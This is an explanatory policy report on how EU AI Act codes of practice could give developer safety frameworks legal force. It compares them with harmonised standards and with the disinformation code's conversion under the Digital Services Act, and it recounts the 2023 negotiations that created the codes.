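# EU AI Act codes of practice as a route for developer safety frameworks into law

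## Developer safety frameworks and the EU's ways of filling in general duties

A developer safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company explains how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The leading developers published the first frameworks in 2023 and 2024, when no European Union law required one. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the companies behind the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the detail to codes of practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply. The first code for such models, published on 10 July 2025, calls for a safety framework from each signatory with a sufficiently powerful model.

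### What a framework contains

At least twelve companies had published or announced a safety framework by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Naver. More than half of the frameworks dated from 2025.

Most frameworks start from a short list of risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour by the models. For these risks the company sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections. It then tests each new model, trying to draw out everything the model can do, because a less thorough test would understate the danger. If the model reaches a threshold, the framework calls for safeguards. Some protect the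 model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Others restrict who may use the model and for what. The strictest measure is to delay the model's release or pause development.

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models could help someone build a biological weapon. None of the companies had shown that its model could do this.

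Bengio and colleagues found no clear method for defining an acceptable level of risk or for linking a given capability to that level. Companies often don't state their threshold, so readers have to infer it from what the companies promise to do.

A company could change all of this at will because it wrote the policy, ran or commissioned the tests, judged the results and decided what followed. No EU authority had to approve the text or any later edit, so a company that backed away from its commitments risked mainly bad publicity. This freedom also lets a company revise a voluntary policy quickly when it learns something new. But one study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights.

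### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, must then agree on a text. They usually do so in a trilogue, which the European Ombudsman describes as an informal stage of direct negotiation between Parliament and Council, with the Commission assisting. Each institution brings its own negotiators and mandate, and The Parliament Magazine reports that the talks take place behind closed doors. Virtually all EU laws now pass through trilogues, although the practice has no legal basis in the EU's treaties, according to the foreword to Dionigi and Koop's *Investigation of informal trilogue negotiations since the Lisbon Treaty*.

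The AI Act took this path, starting with the Commission's proposal in 2021. According to the European Sources Online chronology, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023, and the negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The formal votes followed in March and May 2024. The negotiators added codes of practice for AI models to the text only during the closed negotiations.

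The AI Act is a regulation, meaning a law that binds directly in every EU member state. CBI's *How are laws made and passed in the EU* explains that a directive instead sets a result and leaves each state to reach it through national law.

Both kinds of law tend to state aims without specifying how to meet them. The AI Act requires companies to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, but it does not list the required tests or the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. If legislators had written such details into the Act in 2023, they would have had to amend it with every new generation of models.

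Other texts therefore provide the detail. In guidelines, the Commission explains how it interprets the law. An implementing act goes further. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it is a legal act in which the Commission usually sets uniform conditions for applying a law that needs them. Standards and codes let a company pursue the same aim in another way, and their force comes from what the company gains by following them.

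### Standards and the presumption of conformity

The EU's best-established way to fill in the details of an aim is the harmonised standard. The Commission asks a European standards body to write a technical standard and, if it accepts the result, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A manufacturer that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

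The EU's toy safety directive, for example, requires that a toy's moving parts pose no risk, or only the minimum risk inherent in playing with it. A toymaker cannot measure that directly, so the standard EN 71-1, from the European Committee for Standardisation, sets tests that a laboratory can run. For ride-on toys, testers try rods of set thicknesses in the gaps near the wheels. A gap that admits the thin rod but not the thick one fails, because it could trap a child's finger. A toymaker whose toy passes can sell it throughout the EU, and the toy is presumed to comply with the directive's requirement. A toymaker who prefers another design may ignore the standard, but must then prove the toy safe by other means.

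The European Commission can also withdraw the presumption, as it did for one type of toy in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1785* (2025). In January 2024 Germany objected that EN 71-1 did not make "wave rollers" safe. A child sits low on these toys and steers and drives them with the feet, which leaves both hands free near exposed wheels that can crush or tear off a finger. The committee behind the standard replied that the toy involved in an accident seemed to break the existing rules anyway, though it was already drafting stricter ones. Germany answered that the new draft confirmed the existing standard was inadequate. In September 2025 the Commission agreed with Germany and withdrew the presumption for wave rollers under two clauses of the standard, leaving the rest of it in force.

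A harmonised standard is voluntary, but a company that follows it can be nearly certain of complying with the law. The public also benefits, because a government can challenge the standard and the Commission can restrict it. A company's private safety policy, however good it is, provides neither that legal certainty nor those public checks.

### From self-regulation to binding rules

EU law has terms for arrangements that fall between a private promise and a statute. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2018/1808* (2018), a law on audiovisual media, describes self-regulation as a voluntary initiative in which companies and other groups adopt common guidelines "amongst themselves and for themselves", and also monitor and enforce those guidelines. Co-regulation adds a legal link to the state. Public authorities share the regulatory role by recognising the scheme and auditing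 how it runs, and they should be able to step in if it misses its objectives.

By that definition, the early developer frameworks were hardly even self-regulation, because the companies each wrote their own and had no common text to enforce. The table lists the main instruments roughly in order of legal force.

| Instrument | Who writes it | What it means for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Developer safety framework | The company itself | No legal status of its own in EU law |
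| Self-regulatory code | Companies and other groups together | The participants police themselves |
| Code of practice under the AI Act | For the first code, independent experts, with companies and others contributing and the AI Office overseeing | Voluntary; a signatory can use it to demonstrate compliance |
| Harmonised standard | A European standards body, at the Commission's request | Voluntary; following it brings a presumption of conformity |
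| Implementing act laying down common rules | The Commission, under a procedure involving the member states | Binding |
| Regulation | Parliament and Council | Binding |

Parliament and the Council also learned from earlier media codes that such codes worked better with a "legislative backstop", the prospect of binding rules if the voluntary ones failed. The codes also needed specific targets, independent monitoring and effective enforcement. The think tank interface describes codes of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a bridge between self-regulation and binding law. It says nobody has settled exactly where voluntary cooperation ends and enforceable obligation begins.

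### The AI Act's rules for the most capable models

Most of the AI Act concerns uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts them into four levels of risk. The top level covers banned practices such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, and the other two carry light duties or none. A large language model fits this scheme badly, because the same model can write poems, sort job applications and help a chemist. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models.

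The European Commission's online copy of *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products. Models still in research or prototyping do not count until they reach the market. The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company that offers its model for free is still a provider, and a Californian company becomes one once it offers its model in the EU.

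All providers of these models have duties on documentation and copyright, with some relief for openly released models. Providers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties. The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights. The harm must be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model.

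Because the "most advanced" models change over time, the Act also presumes that a model belongs in the top tier if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need over three hundred years to do this, so developers run thousands of chips at once. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros and counted only "a handful of companies" with models in this tier. The Commission can change the threshold as the technology develops.

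The AI Office, which is part of the Commission and has no separate legal identity under the Act, supervises these providers. The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, advises on how to apply the Act. Under *Article 56*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes of practice and may invite providers to take part. Civil society groups, academics and other companies may support the work. The AI Office and the Board originally shared the task of judging whether a finished code covers the Act's duties. Since July 2026 the Commission has had that task, and it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

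Article 56 also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself, by implementing act, if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. Companies that disliked the drafts had to weigh them against whatever the Commission might impose instead.

A code is weaker than a toy standard in that following it brings no presumption of conformity. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the first set of amendments to the Act, confirms this. Providers can still rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available.

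### When the duties began to bind

The Act took effect in stages, set out in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties of general-purpose model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, just over three weeks after the first code appeared, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office could discuss these duties with providers but could not punish neglect. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

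The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change these dates, but they did postpone the main rules for high-risk AI. The rules moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as sorting job applications, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Parliament and the Council gave delays in technical standards as one reason. The code of practice also missed its deadline of 2 May 2025, by ten weeks, but it was ready before the duties it covers began to apply.

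As the Commission set out in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office has new powers to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or have a model withdrawn from the market. It prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if those fail.

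A regulator with such powers still needs a definite standard to check a company's conduct against, and the first code has each signatory write much of that standard itself. Whether the AI Office can use a company's own framework to hold it to the law depends on how binding the framework is. If the company must keep to it and answer to the AI Office when it loosens a threshold, its earlier promise has gained legal force, but the law has added little beyond paperwork if the company can rewrite the framework whenever a commitment becomes inconvenient.

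## An earlier case: how the disinformation code was brought under the Digital Services Act

The EU had already brought one voluntary code for technology companies under a law. The Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018 as a voluntary agreement within the industry. Since 1 July 2025, a revised version has been a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and the largest platforms that sign it must pay independent auditors to check whether they comply. A few months before that date, the platforms dropped nearly a third of the measures they had signed up to.

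### The code before the law, 2018 to 2023

*The Code*, the signatories' page on the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's website, calls the 2018 version an effective tool during elections and the coronavirus pandemic. The Commission, however, found shortcomings when it assessed the first period, and in May 2021 it published guidance on fixing them. The guidance called for more signatories, a wider range of commitments, and indicators that outsiders could use to judge performance. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a group that studies disinformation, has doubted from the outset that a voluntary instrument can deal with problems rooted in the platforms' business models.

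On 16 June 2022, 34 organisations signed a strengthened code, more than twice as many as in 2018. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter, as well as fact-checkers, advertising bodies and campaign groups. The new text had 43 commitments, broken down into 128 measures. These included keeping advertising money away from disinformation, labelling political adverts, paying fact-checkers fairly and giving researchers access to data. Signatories had to report on their measures in words and figures. For example, a platform that promised to promote media literacy had to say how often users saw its media literacy tool.

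Some fact-checkers and campaign groups had helped write the code but were still wary of it. They cautioned in Avaaz's *EU Disinformation Code* (2022) that a new code would not necessarily change how the big companies act.

In *But did they really?*, Mündges and Park (2024) reviewed the first reports under the code, which Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter submitted in early 2023, and found the companies only partly compliant. Figures were often missing or unreliable, and written answers lacked detail or relevance. A team of nine academics found that 55% of the requests for written information had gone unanswered or had drawn irrelevant or unclear answers, according to The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds*.

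Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought in late 2022, was the only major platform that failed to send a complete report, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Twitter Withdraws From EU Disinformation Code, Commissioner Says*. It left the code in May 2023, as any signatory could do by notifying the others. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, conceded that the code was voluntary but warned that Twitter's compliance with EU law, by which she meant the DSA, would be "scrutinised vigorously and urgently".

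### How the DSA gives a code weight

The DSA's heaviest rules apply to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that these companies must first assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including harm to elections, public health and children. Article 35 then requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. Much disinformation is legal, so this duty goes beyond removing illegal posts. A company must consider whether the design of its service, including its recommendation algorithms, is making the problem worse.

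Article 35 doesn't specify how much risk mitigation is enough, and a code of conduct can fill that gap. Under Article 45, when a significant systemic risk affects several very large services, the Commission may invite them to draw up a code together with regulators and civil society groups. The code can contain specific measures and a reporting schedule. Articles 46 and 47 provide for further codes, on online advertising and accessibility, but Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025) points out that neither is directly linked to Article 35.

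The disinformation code was older than the DSA, so its signatories had to apply for recognition. Hermanns (2025) describes the process in *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice*. The signatories applied in October 2024. On 13 February 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, separately concluded that the code met the DSA's conditions. Both also asked for more work on a rapid-response system for elections and crises, and on "structural indicators" to help measure the code's impact. The code's text hardly changed. The signatories asked for the new status to start on 1 July.

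That status has two practical consequences for a very large platform. The first concerns its duty to mitigate risks. The European Commission said in *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) that it may treat full adherence to the code as an appropriate way of mitigating risk, but it did not promise to. When it brought a related code on hate speech under the DSA in January 2025, the Commission said that taking part "does not in itself presume compliance", as quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission officially integrates Code of Conduct on countering hate speech*.

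The other is the audit that Article 37 requires each very large platform to commission from an independent auditor, at least once a year and at its own expense. The auditor checks compliance with the DSA's own obligations and with any commitments the company has made under codes of conduct. For each item the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and where something is wrong it recommends a remedy and a timetable. The company then has a month to report on what it will do and to explain why if it rejects a recommendation.

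A company that stays out of a code has no commitments for the auditor to check, but it still has to satisfy Article 35 some other way. Under Recital 104, if a company refuses the Commission's invitation to take part in a code "without proper explanations", the Commission may take that into account when deciding whether the company has broken the DSA. (Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which explain its purpose and don't create duties of their own.) Any fine comes at the end of a long process: requests for information, a formal investigation, preliminary findings and a final decision. The fine can be up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, but the company can avoid it by offering changes that the Commission makes binding. The Commission can't fine a company for breaching a code as such, only for breaching the DSA.

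### What the platforms dropped before the conversion

The disinformation code has always let each signatory pick its measures. Under the preamble to the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a company lists the measures it accepts in a "subscription document" and gives reasons for leaving others out. It may later drop any that cease to be "relevant, pertinent and practicable" for its services. It must first discuss the change with the code's task-force, which the Commission chairs, but the preamble gives the task-force no veto. The preamble also let companies submit a revised list with their request for conversion, and the Commission and the Board would base their assessment on that list.

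The companies used that clause. The Commission published the new lists on 22 January 2025, and Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared them with those of 2022. The organisation is a signatory of the code and wants it to be strong, but its figures come directly from the companies' documents. Its total of 132 measures includes four commitments that have no measures, each counted as one.

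| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | −57% |
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn (Microsoft) | 99 | 47 | −53% |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | −39% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube (Google) | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram (Meta) | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| Facebook (Meta) | 112 | 96 | −14% |
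| WhatsApp (Meta) | 33 | 30 | −9% |
| Messenger (Meta) | 34 | 31 | −9% |
| Average | 76.8 | 52.8 | −31% |

The average understates the loss because many of the surviving measures are administrative, such as filing reports, maintaining a shared website and attending the task-force. Excluding those, the average number of measures per service fell by 44%, from about 44 to about 25. Measures to support fact-checkers fell most, by 64%, followed by those on political advertising (55%) and help for researchers (52%). Every platform dropped the commitment to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers requesting data.

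Some of the reasons companies gave for dropping measures are stronger than others. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped all the measures on political adverts because they don't accept such adverts. That is partly fair, but Democracy Reporting International replies that a ban also needs enforcing, and that political actors got round TikTok's during the Romanian elections. Google dropped every fact-checking measure for Search and YouTube as neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable", which is the wording of the code's exit clause. LinkedIn said fact-checking was out of proportion to its risks, but in its August 2024 risk assessment it had rated the risk of election misinformation "high" and listed work with external fact-checkers among its remedies.

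Meta kept most of its fact-checking measures for Facebook and Instagram but said it would continue to assess whether they still applied. Two weeks earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programmes in the United States. TikTok would keep its remaining fact-checking commitments only if similar services did the same.

### Audits and decisions since July 2025

Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced signatories' first reports under Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) says the platforms' first reports under the converted code covered July to December 2025 and came out in March 2026. Audits take longer. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* places the disinformation code in the 2025–2026 audit cycle, the third since the DSA began to apply. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott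 and Jahangir, 2026) notes that platforms were publishing the reports from that cycle in late 2026, and that some were still missing on 1 December. Auditors' evidence on whether platforms keep to the code was only beginning to arrive nearly two years after the Commission endorsed it.

The hate speech code entered the audits a year earlier, so it gives some idea of what to expect. Seven very large platforms had signed it, and five of them included it in their 2025 audit reports. TikTok left it out, and X (formerly Twitter), which has stayed in this code, didn't report on individual commitments. At YouTube, the accounting firm EY examined just over four months of conduct and made recommendations on two commitments about reviewing and removing illegal hate speech, according to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025). So auditors examine code commitments one by one, and a company has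 to respond publicly to their recommendations.

Audit verdicts are harder to interpret. One negative finding makes the opinion on the whole service negative, so 19 platforms received negative opinions in 2025 even though auditors were satisfied on 94% of the individual obligations. EY failed Google Shopping on one obligation because a policy on product ratings lacked a short summary. Auditors have been more timid on the large questions. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed all 19 reports from the first cycle and found that auditors had mostly checked procedure, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and matched each risk to a measure. Only X received negative opinions on the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

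The disinformation code allows the same treatment. Under its preamble, each platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and these are expected to differ between companies. An auditor can therefore confirm that a platform met its own interpretation of a commitment without assessing whether that interpretation was a good one.

People outside the companies have seen little improvement. EFCSN, a European network of fact-checking organisations, found in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some platforms which had ignored commitments for years were now formally abandoning them while still presenting themselves as signatories. *Accountability in name only* (2026) surveyed fact-checkers in 21 EU countries and found that they remained peripheral and knew little about how their work influenced the platforms' decisions. EU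 DisinfoLab complained in July 2026 that the code still had no definition of success. It argued that counting labels and deleted posts measures activity, while the aim is to reduce the reach and revenue of those who spread disinformation. It added that the Board had not mentioned the code at its most recent meeting.

In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first DSA fine, €120 million, on X for poor advertising transparency and a verification badge that misled users. It later fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million in connection with illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods. Neither case was based on a promise in the disinformation code, which X had left and AliExpress had never signed.

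### Heavier promises, and fewer of them

Bringing the code under the Act did give its surviving promises legal weight. Before July 2025, a platform could sign a measure, ignore it and file a vague report, and only researchers and campaigners would object. Now an auditor must give an opinion on the measure, the company must respond to criticism within a month, and the Commission can use the record in a case under Article 35. Reporting under the code also produces information that the law alone does not. Democracy Reporting International found that these reports were the only source of figures on how many researchers had applied for platform data and how many had been turned away.

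The cuts suggest that the companies took the change seriously. Platforms had neglected commitments for years without formally dropping them, which makes sense if breaking them had no consequences. They formally dropped them when auditors were about to start checking. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" as a reason for dropping several measures and called terms such as "media literacy" too vague to audit.

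But fear of audits can't be the whole explanation. All the big platforms faced the same auditing rules, yet Microsoft cut the lists for its services by more than half, while Meta cut those for Facebook and Instagram by about 15%. Politics probably also played a part, since the new lists appeared in the week a US administration hostile to European platform rules took office. Interface suggests that some companies withdrew to please it.

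Whatever their motives, the companies decided just before the audits began how much of the code would become auditable. The Commission endorsed the code three weeks after publishing the shortened lists. Interface warns that a platform can pass an audit on the few commitments it kept and then cite the result as evidence that it takes disinformation seriously. The Commission partly addresses this by offering credit only for "full adherence". But under the preamble, full adherence means signing every measure relevant to the service, and the company makes the first judgement of what is relevant.

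### Whether the code is still voluntary

A different complaint is that the DSA has made a voluntary code compulsory. Interface calls codes of conduct "de facto binding", because a platform that declines an invitation to take part risks an investigation and a fine. Even Democracy Reporting International, which supports the code, describes it as "legally binding". If the code were binding, the Commission could impose rules on lawful speech without a vote by Parliament and the Council.

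The text of the DSA doesn't support this. Under Recital 103, public oversight of codes should not impair their voluntary nature or the freedom to decide whether to take part. Recital 104 concerns refusal without proper explanation, so it doesn't apply to a company that gives its reasons. The company's binding obligations come from Article 35, which applies whether or not it signs the code.

X left the disinformation code in 2023, and by November 2025 the Commission had taken no action against it for leaving, according to Interface. Google and Microsoft renounced fact-checking entirely and remained signatories in good standing.

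The complaint still has some merit. "Systemic risk" is a vague term, and a company that can't tell what the law requires will be drawn to the one text the Commission has endorsed. If it chooses another approach, it has to show that the approach works, which takes effort and leaves it exposed if the Commission disagrees. That pressure deserves watching when it affects lawful speech, but so far it has been too weak to keep Google Search signed up to any fact-checking measure.

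### How AI Act codes differ

The disinformation code's signatories wrote it themselves, working from the Commission's guidance, and the first version came four years before the DSA. They also chose when to apply for conversion and what to submit. The first AI code was based on an existing law, and independent experts drafted it. The Commission could also write common rules if that code failed, which was a stronger fallback than anything in Article 45 of the DSA. Under Article 45, if signatories systematically fail to comply with a code, the Commission and the Board may only "invite" them to take the necessary action.

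The DSA is stricter than the AI Act on auditing, because it requires a yearly independent audit that covers code commitments. The AI Act has no equivalent, so the AI Office has to check for itself whether a provider keeps its commitments. This avoids relying on auditors who are paid by the company and work from the company's benchmarks, but it makes the checking depend on the staff and attention of one office. Staffing is a concern under the DSA too, where EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) of 4 November described the Commission's enforcement as understaffed.

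The duties behind the codes also differ. Article 35 of the DSA concerns a service's effects on public life, including those of legal speech, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk apply to the model itself and cover dangers such as help with building weapons, where there is less dispute about the harm and more about how to measure the risk. The DSA's maximum fine, as a share of turnover, is twice the AI Act's maximum for model providers. A company can now be subject to both laws. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, so OpenAI must assess the service's risks and have it audited every year, as well as meet the AI Act's duties for the models the service uses.

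## How codes of practice entered the AI Act in late 2023

Negotiators added codes of practice for AI models to the AI Act in the last three weeks before the political deal of December 2023. Neither Parliament nor the Council had proposed them earlier. The codes came out of a dispute that put the whole law at risk. France, Germany and Italy asked for self-regulation in place of the planned legal duties, but Parliament insisted on keeping duties in the law. The codes became a means of complying with those duties.

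### The positions before November 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) describes how the Council added them under successive presidencies, which rotate among member states every six months. Slovenia proposed exempting such AI from the Act unless someone used it for a purpose the Act covered. France wanted some of the duties for high-risk AI to apply to any general-purpose AI that might be used for high-risk purposes, and the Czech presidency extended this to all of those duties. The Council's position of December 2022 allowed the Commission to adjust the requirements later by implementing act.

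In June 2023 Parliament wrote duties directly into its text for "foundation models", its name for what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. These duties covered the underlying model whatever its eventual use, while the Council's rules applied to systems, such as chatbots. Neither text relied on codes. The closest provision was Parliament's plan for a regular dialogue between the AI Office and developers on compliance and good practice in self-governance.

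By autumn, Parliament and the Council seemed close to agreement. At a trilogue on 24 October, they moved towards a tiered approach, with stricter duties for the most powerful models, most of them from outside Europe. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, circulated a draft on 5 November. It would require all developers to document their models and show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. Two days later, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), Spain proposed giving the Commission exclusive powers to investigate compliance with some of these duties and to demand access to a model. Parliament and the Council still disagreed on which models counted as the most powerful. The Council wanted the Commission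 to set the criteria within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted them in the Act.

The talks broke down on Friday 10 November. France and Germany wanted the approach to foundation models withdrawn, and Parliament's representatives left a technical meeting early. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%" when he left the room.

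On 15 November, Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs leading the negotiations, described a possible way out in which negotiators would omit foundation models from the text and leave the matter to a future AI body and to implementing acts. He added that "delegating is not the desired scenario", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. So Parliament's side was already discussing rules outside the Act before the three governments put their own proposal in writing.

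### "Mandatory self-regulation"

On 18 November 2023, Italy, France and Germany circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a "non-paper", or informal document with no official status. They argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications, so the Act should regulate those rather than the technology itself. For foundation models, they opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

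The mandatory element was small. Developers would have to publish a model card, a document describing a model and its limits, for each foundation model. The governments suggested including, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They took these examples from what developers were already publishing. The codes could also follow the principles that the G7 group of large economies had agreed in its Hiroshima process, and the draft Act's existing article on voluntary codes of conduct.

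A governance body could help write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report one another's breaches, and the authority should make suspected violations public. Nobody would face sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and failed to correct the breaches, the EU could set up a system of sanctions, but only after an impact assessment.

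The governments also opposed separate tiers for foundation models. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, they reasoned that if a code bound only the large, mainly American providers, customers might trust smaller European providers less and buy elsewhere.

The proposal would not have made developer safety frameworks compulsory. A model card only describes a model. The non-paper mentioned the security of models "against abuse" but not capability thresholds or conditions for delaying a release.

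Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, was very pleased with the agreement. "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology", he told Reuters (in Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). A Parliament official called the agreement "a declaration of war" in comments to Euractiv (2023), a news site covering EU policy. On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter that people would see a weakened or failed AI Act as "a historic failure". Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged the three governments not to give in to the industry's claim that regulation would stifle innovation.

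Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, dismissed the plan as lofty principles with no external check and no sanctions. That was a little harsh, since the governments did foresee that a body might check model cards and that sanctions might follow. But neither was certain, and Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it. The non-paper did not explain how its rules would be mandatory before any sanctions were introduced. Bareis also objected that exempting foundation models would shift compliance costs from their developers to the thousands of smaller companies and public agencies that use them.

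### The start-ups' part

Journalists and campaigners attributed the governments' change of course to two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Both argued that regulating foundation models would hold European developers back as they tried to catch up with American and Chinese rivals. According to Fortune (2023), Germany's government strongly supported Aleph Alpha, which had funding from SAP and Bosch.

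The fullest account comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group critical of corporate lobbying. Mistral, which had only 22 employees, was founded in April 2023. Just over two months later, its representatives met the head of the Commission department responsible for the AI Act. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who, while in office in 2022, had called for more regulation and accepted that Europe's rules might differ from America's. In 2023 he helped start an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, which claimed that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, also dined with President Macron. Dust's founder later wrote of being able to say something one week and see the highest level of the state make an announcement based on it the next.

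Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including the chancellor, Olaf Scholz. In lobbying papers obtained by the group LobbyControl, the company insisted that the EU should regulate the application of AI models, not the models themselves. The German government took the same position.

This is good evidence of access, and the government's argument closely matches Aleph Alpha's, but it doesn't prove that the companies changed the governments' minds. Slovenia's presidency had already proposed regulating only the uses of general-purpose AI in 2021, before Mistral existed. The start-ups were also not the only companies lobbying. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reported during 2023 that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI so far that year had been with industry, and Corporate Europe Observatory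 later put the full-year figure at 78%.

On 27 November six trade associations representing the larger companies, including BSA and CCIA, wrote to the negotiators that the duties for foundation models should "allow for a process of co-regulation". This differed slightly from the self-regulation in the non-paper and is closer to what the Act now contains.

Mistral's case for protecting European independence looked weaker in February 2024, when it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. According to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, the companies had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying to soften the Act. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front.

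### The Commission's compromise

The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November, one day after the non-paper. It kept the tiers but softened the rules, and it replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models". Every provider would have to keep technical documentation of the kind found in model cards. Providers of models with systemic risk would have further duties, and the Commission proposed to identify these models at first by computing power. The text also provided for codes of practice, which companies could follow to show that they complied. It did not mention sanctions.

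DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update latest developments and potential roadblocks ahead* (2023) describes the codes as a response to the three governments. The documents were only a day apart, so the Commission was probably responding to positions the governments had already taken in meetings. It still changed their proposal substantially, by attaching codes to duties rather than offering codes in place of them.

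Parliament accepted codes of practice on conditions. In a working document of 24 November, its negotiators said that codes could only supplement transparency rules that applied to all foundation models. They wanted small and medium-sized companies, civil society and academics to draft the codes, a list that left out the large developers. They also wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing for models with systemic risk. The Spanish presidency replied at a meeting on 27 November that it did not intend to go beyond codes, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

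### The presidency's text of 28 November

The next day the presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a full draft, marked for restricted circulation, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The presidency described the draft as containing "only very limited obligations" and codes of practice.

The draft contained two numerical tests for systemic risk. A model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the figure in the final Act. It would be presumed to have a significant impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The article did not make clear whether a model had to meet both tests. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only model above even the final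 Act's 10^25 threshold in March 2024, so the presidency's threshold could have covered at most one model then.

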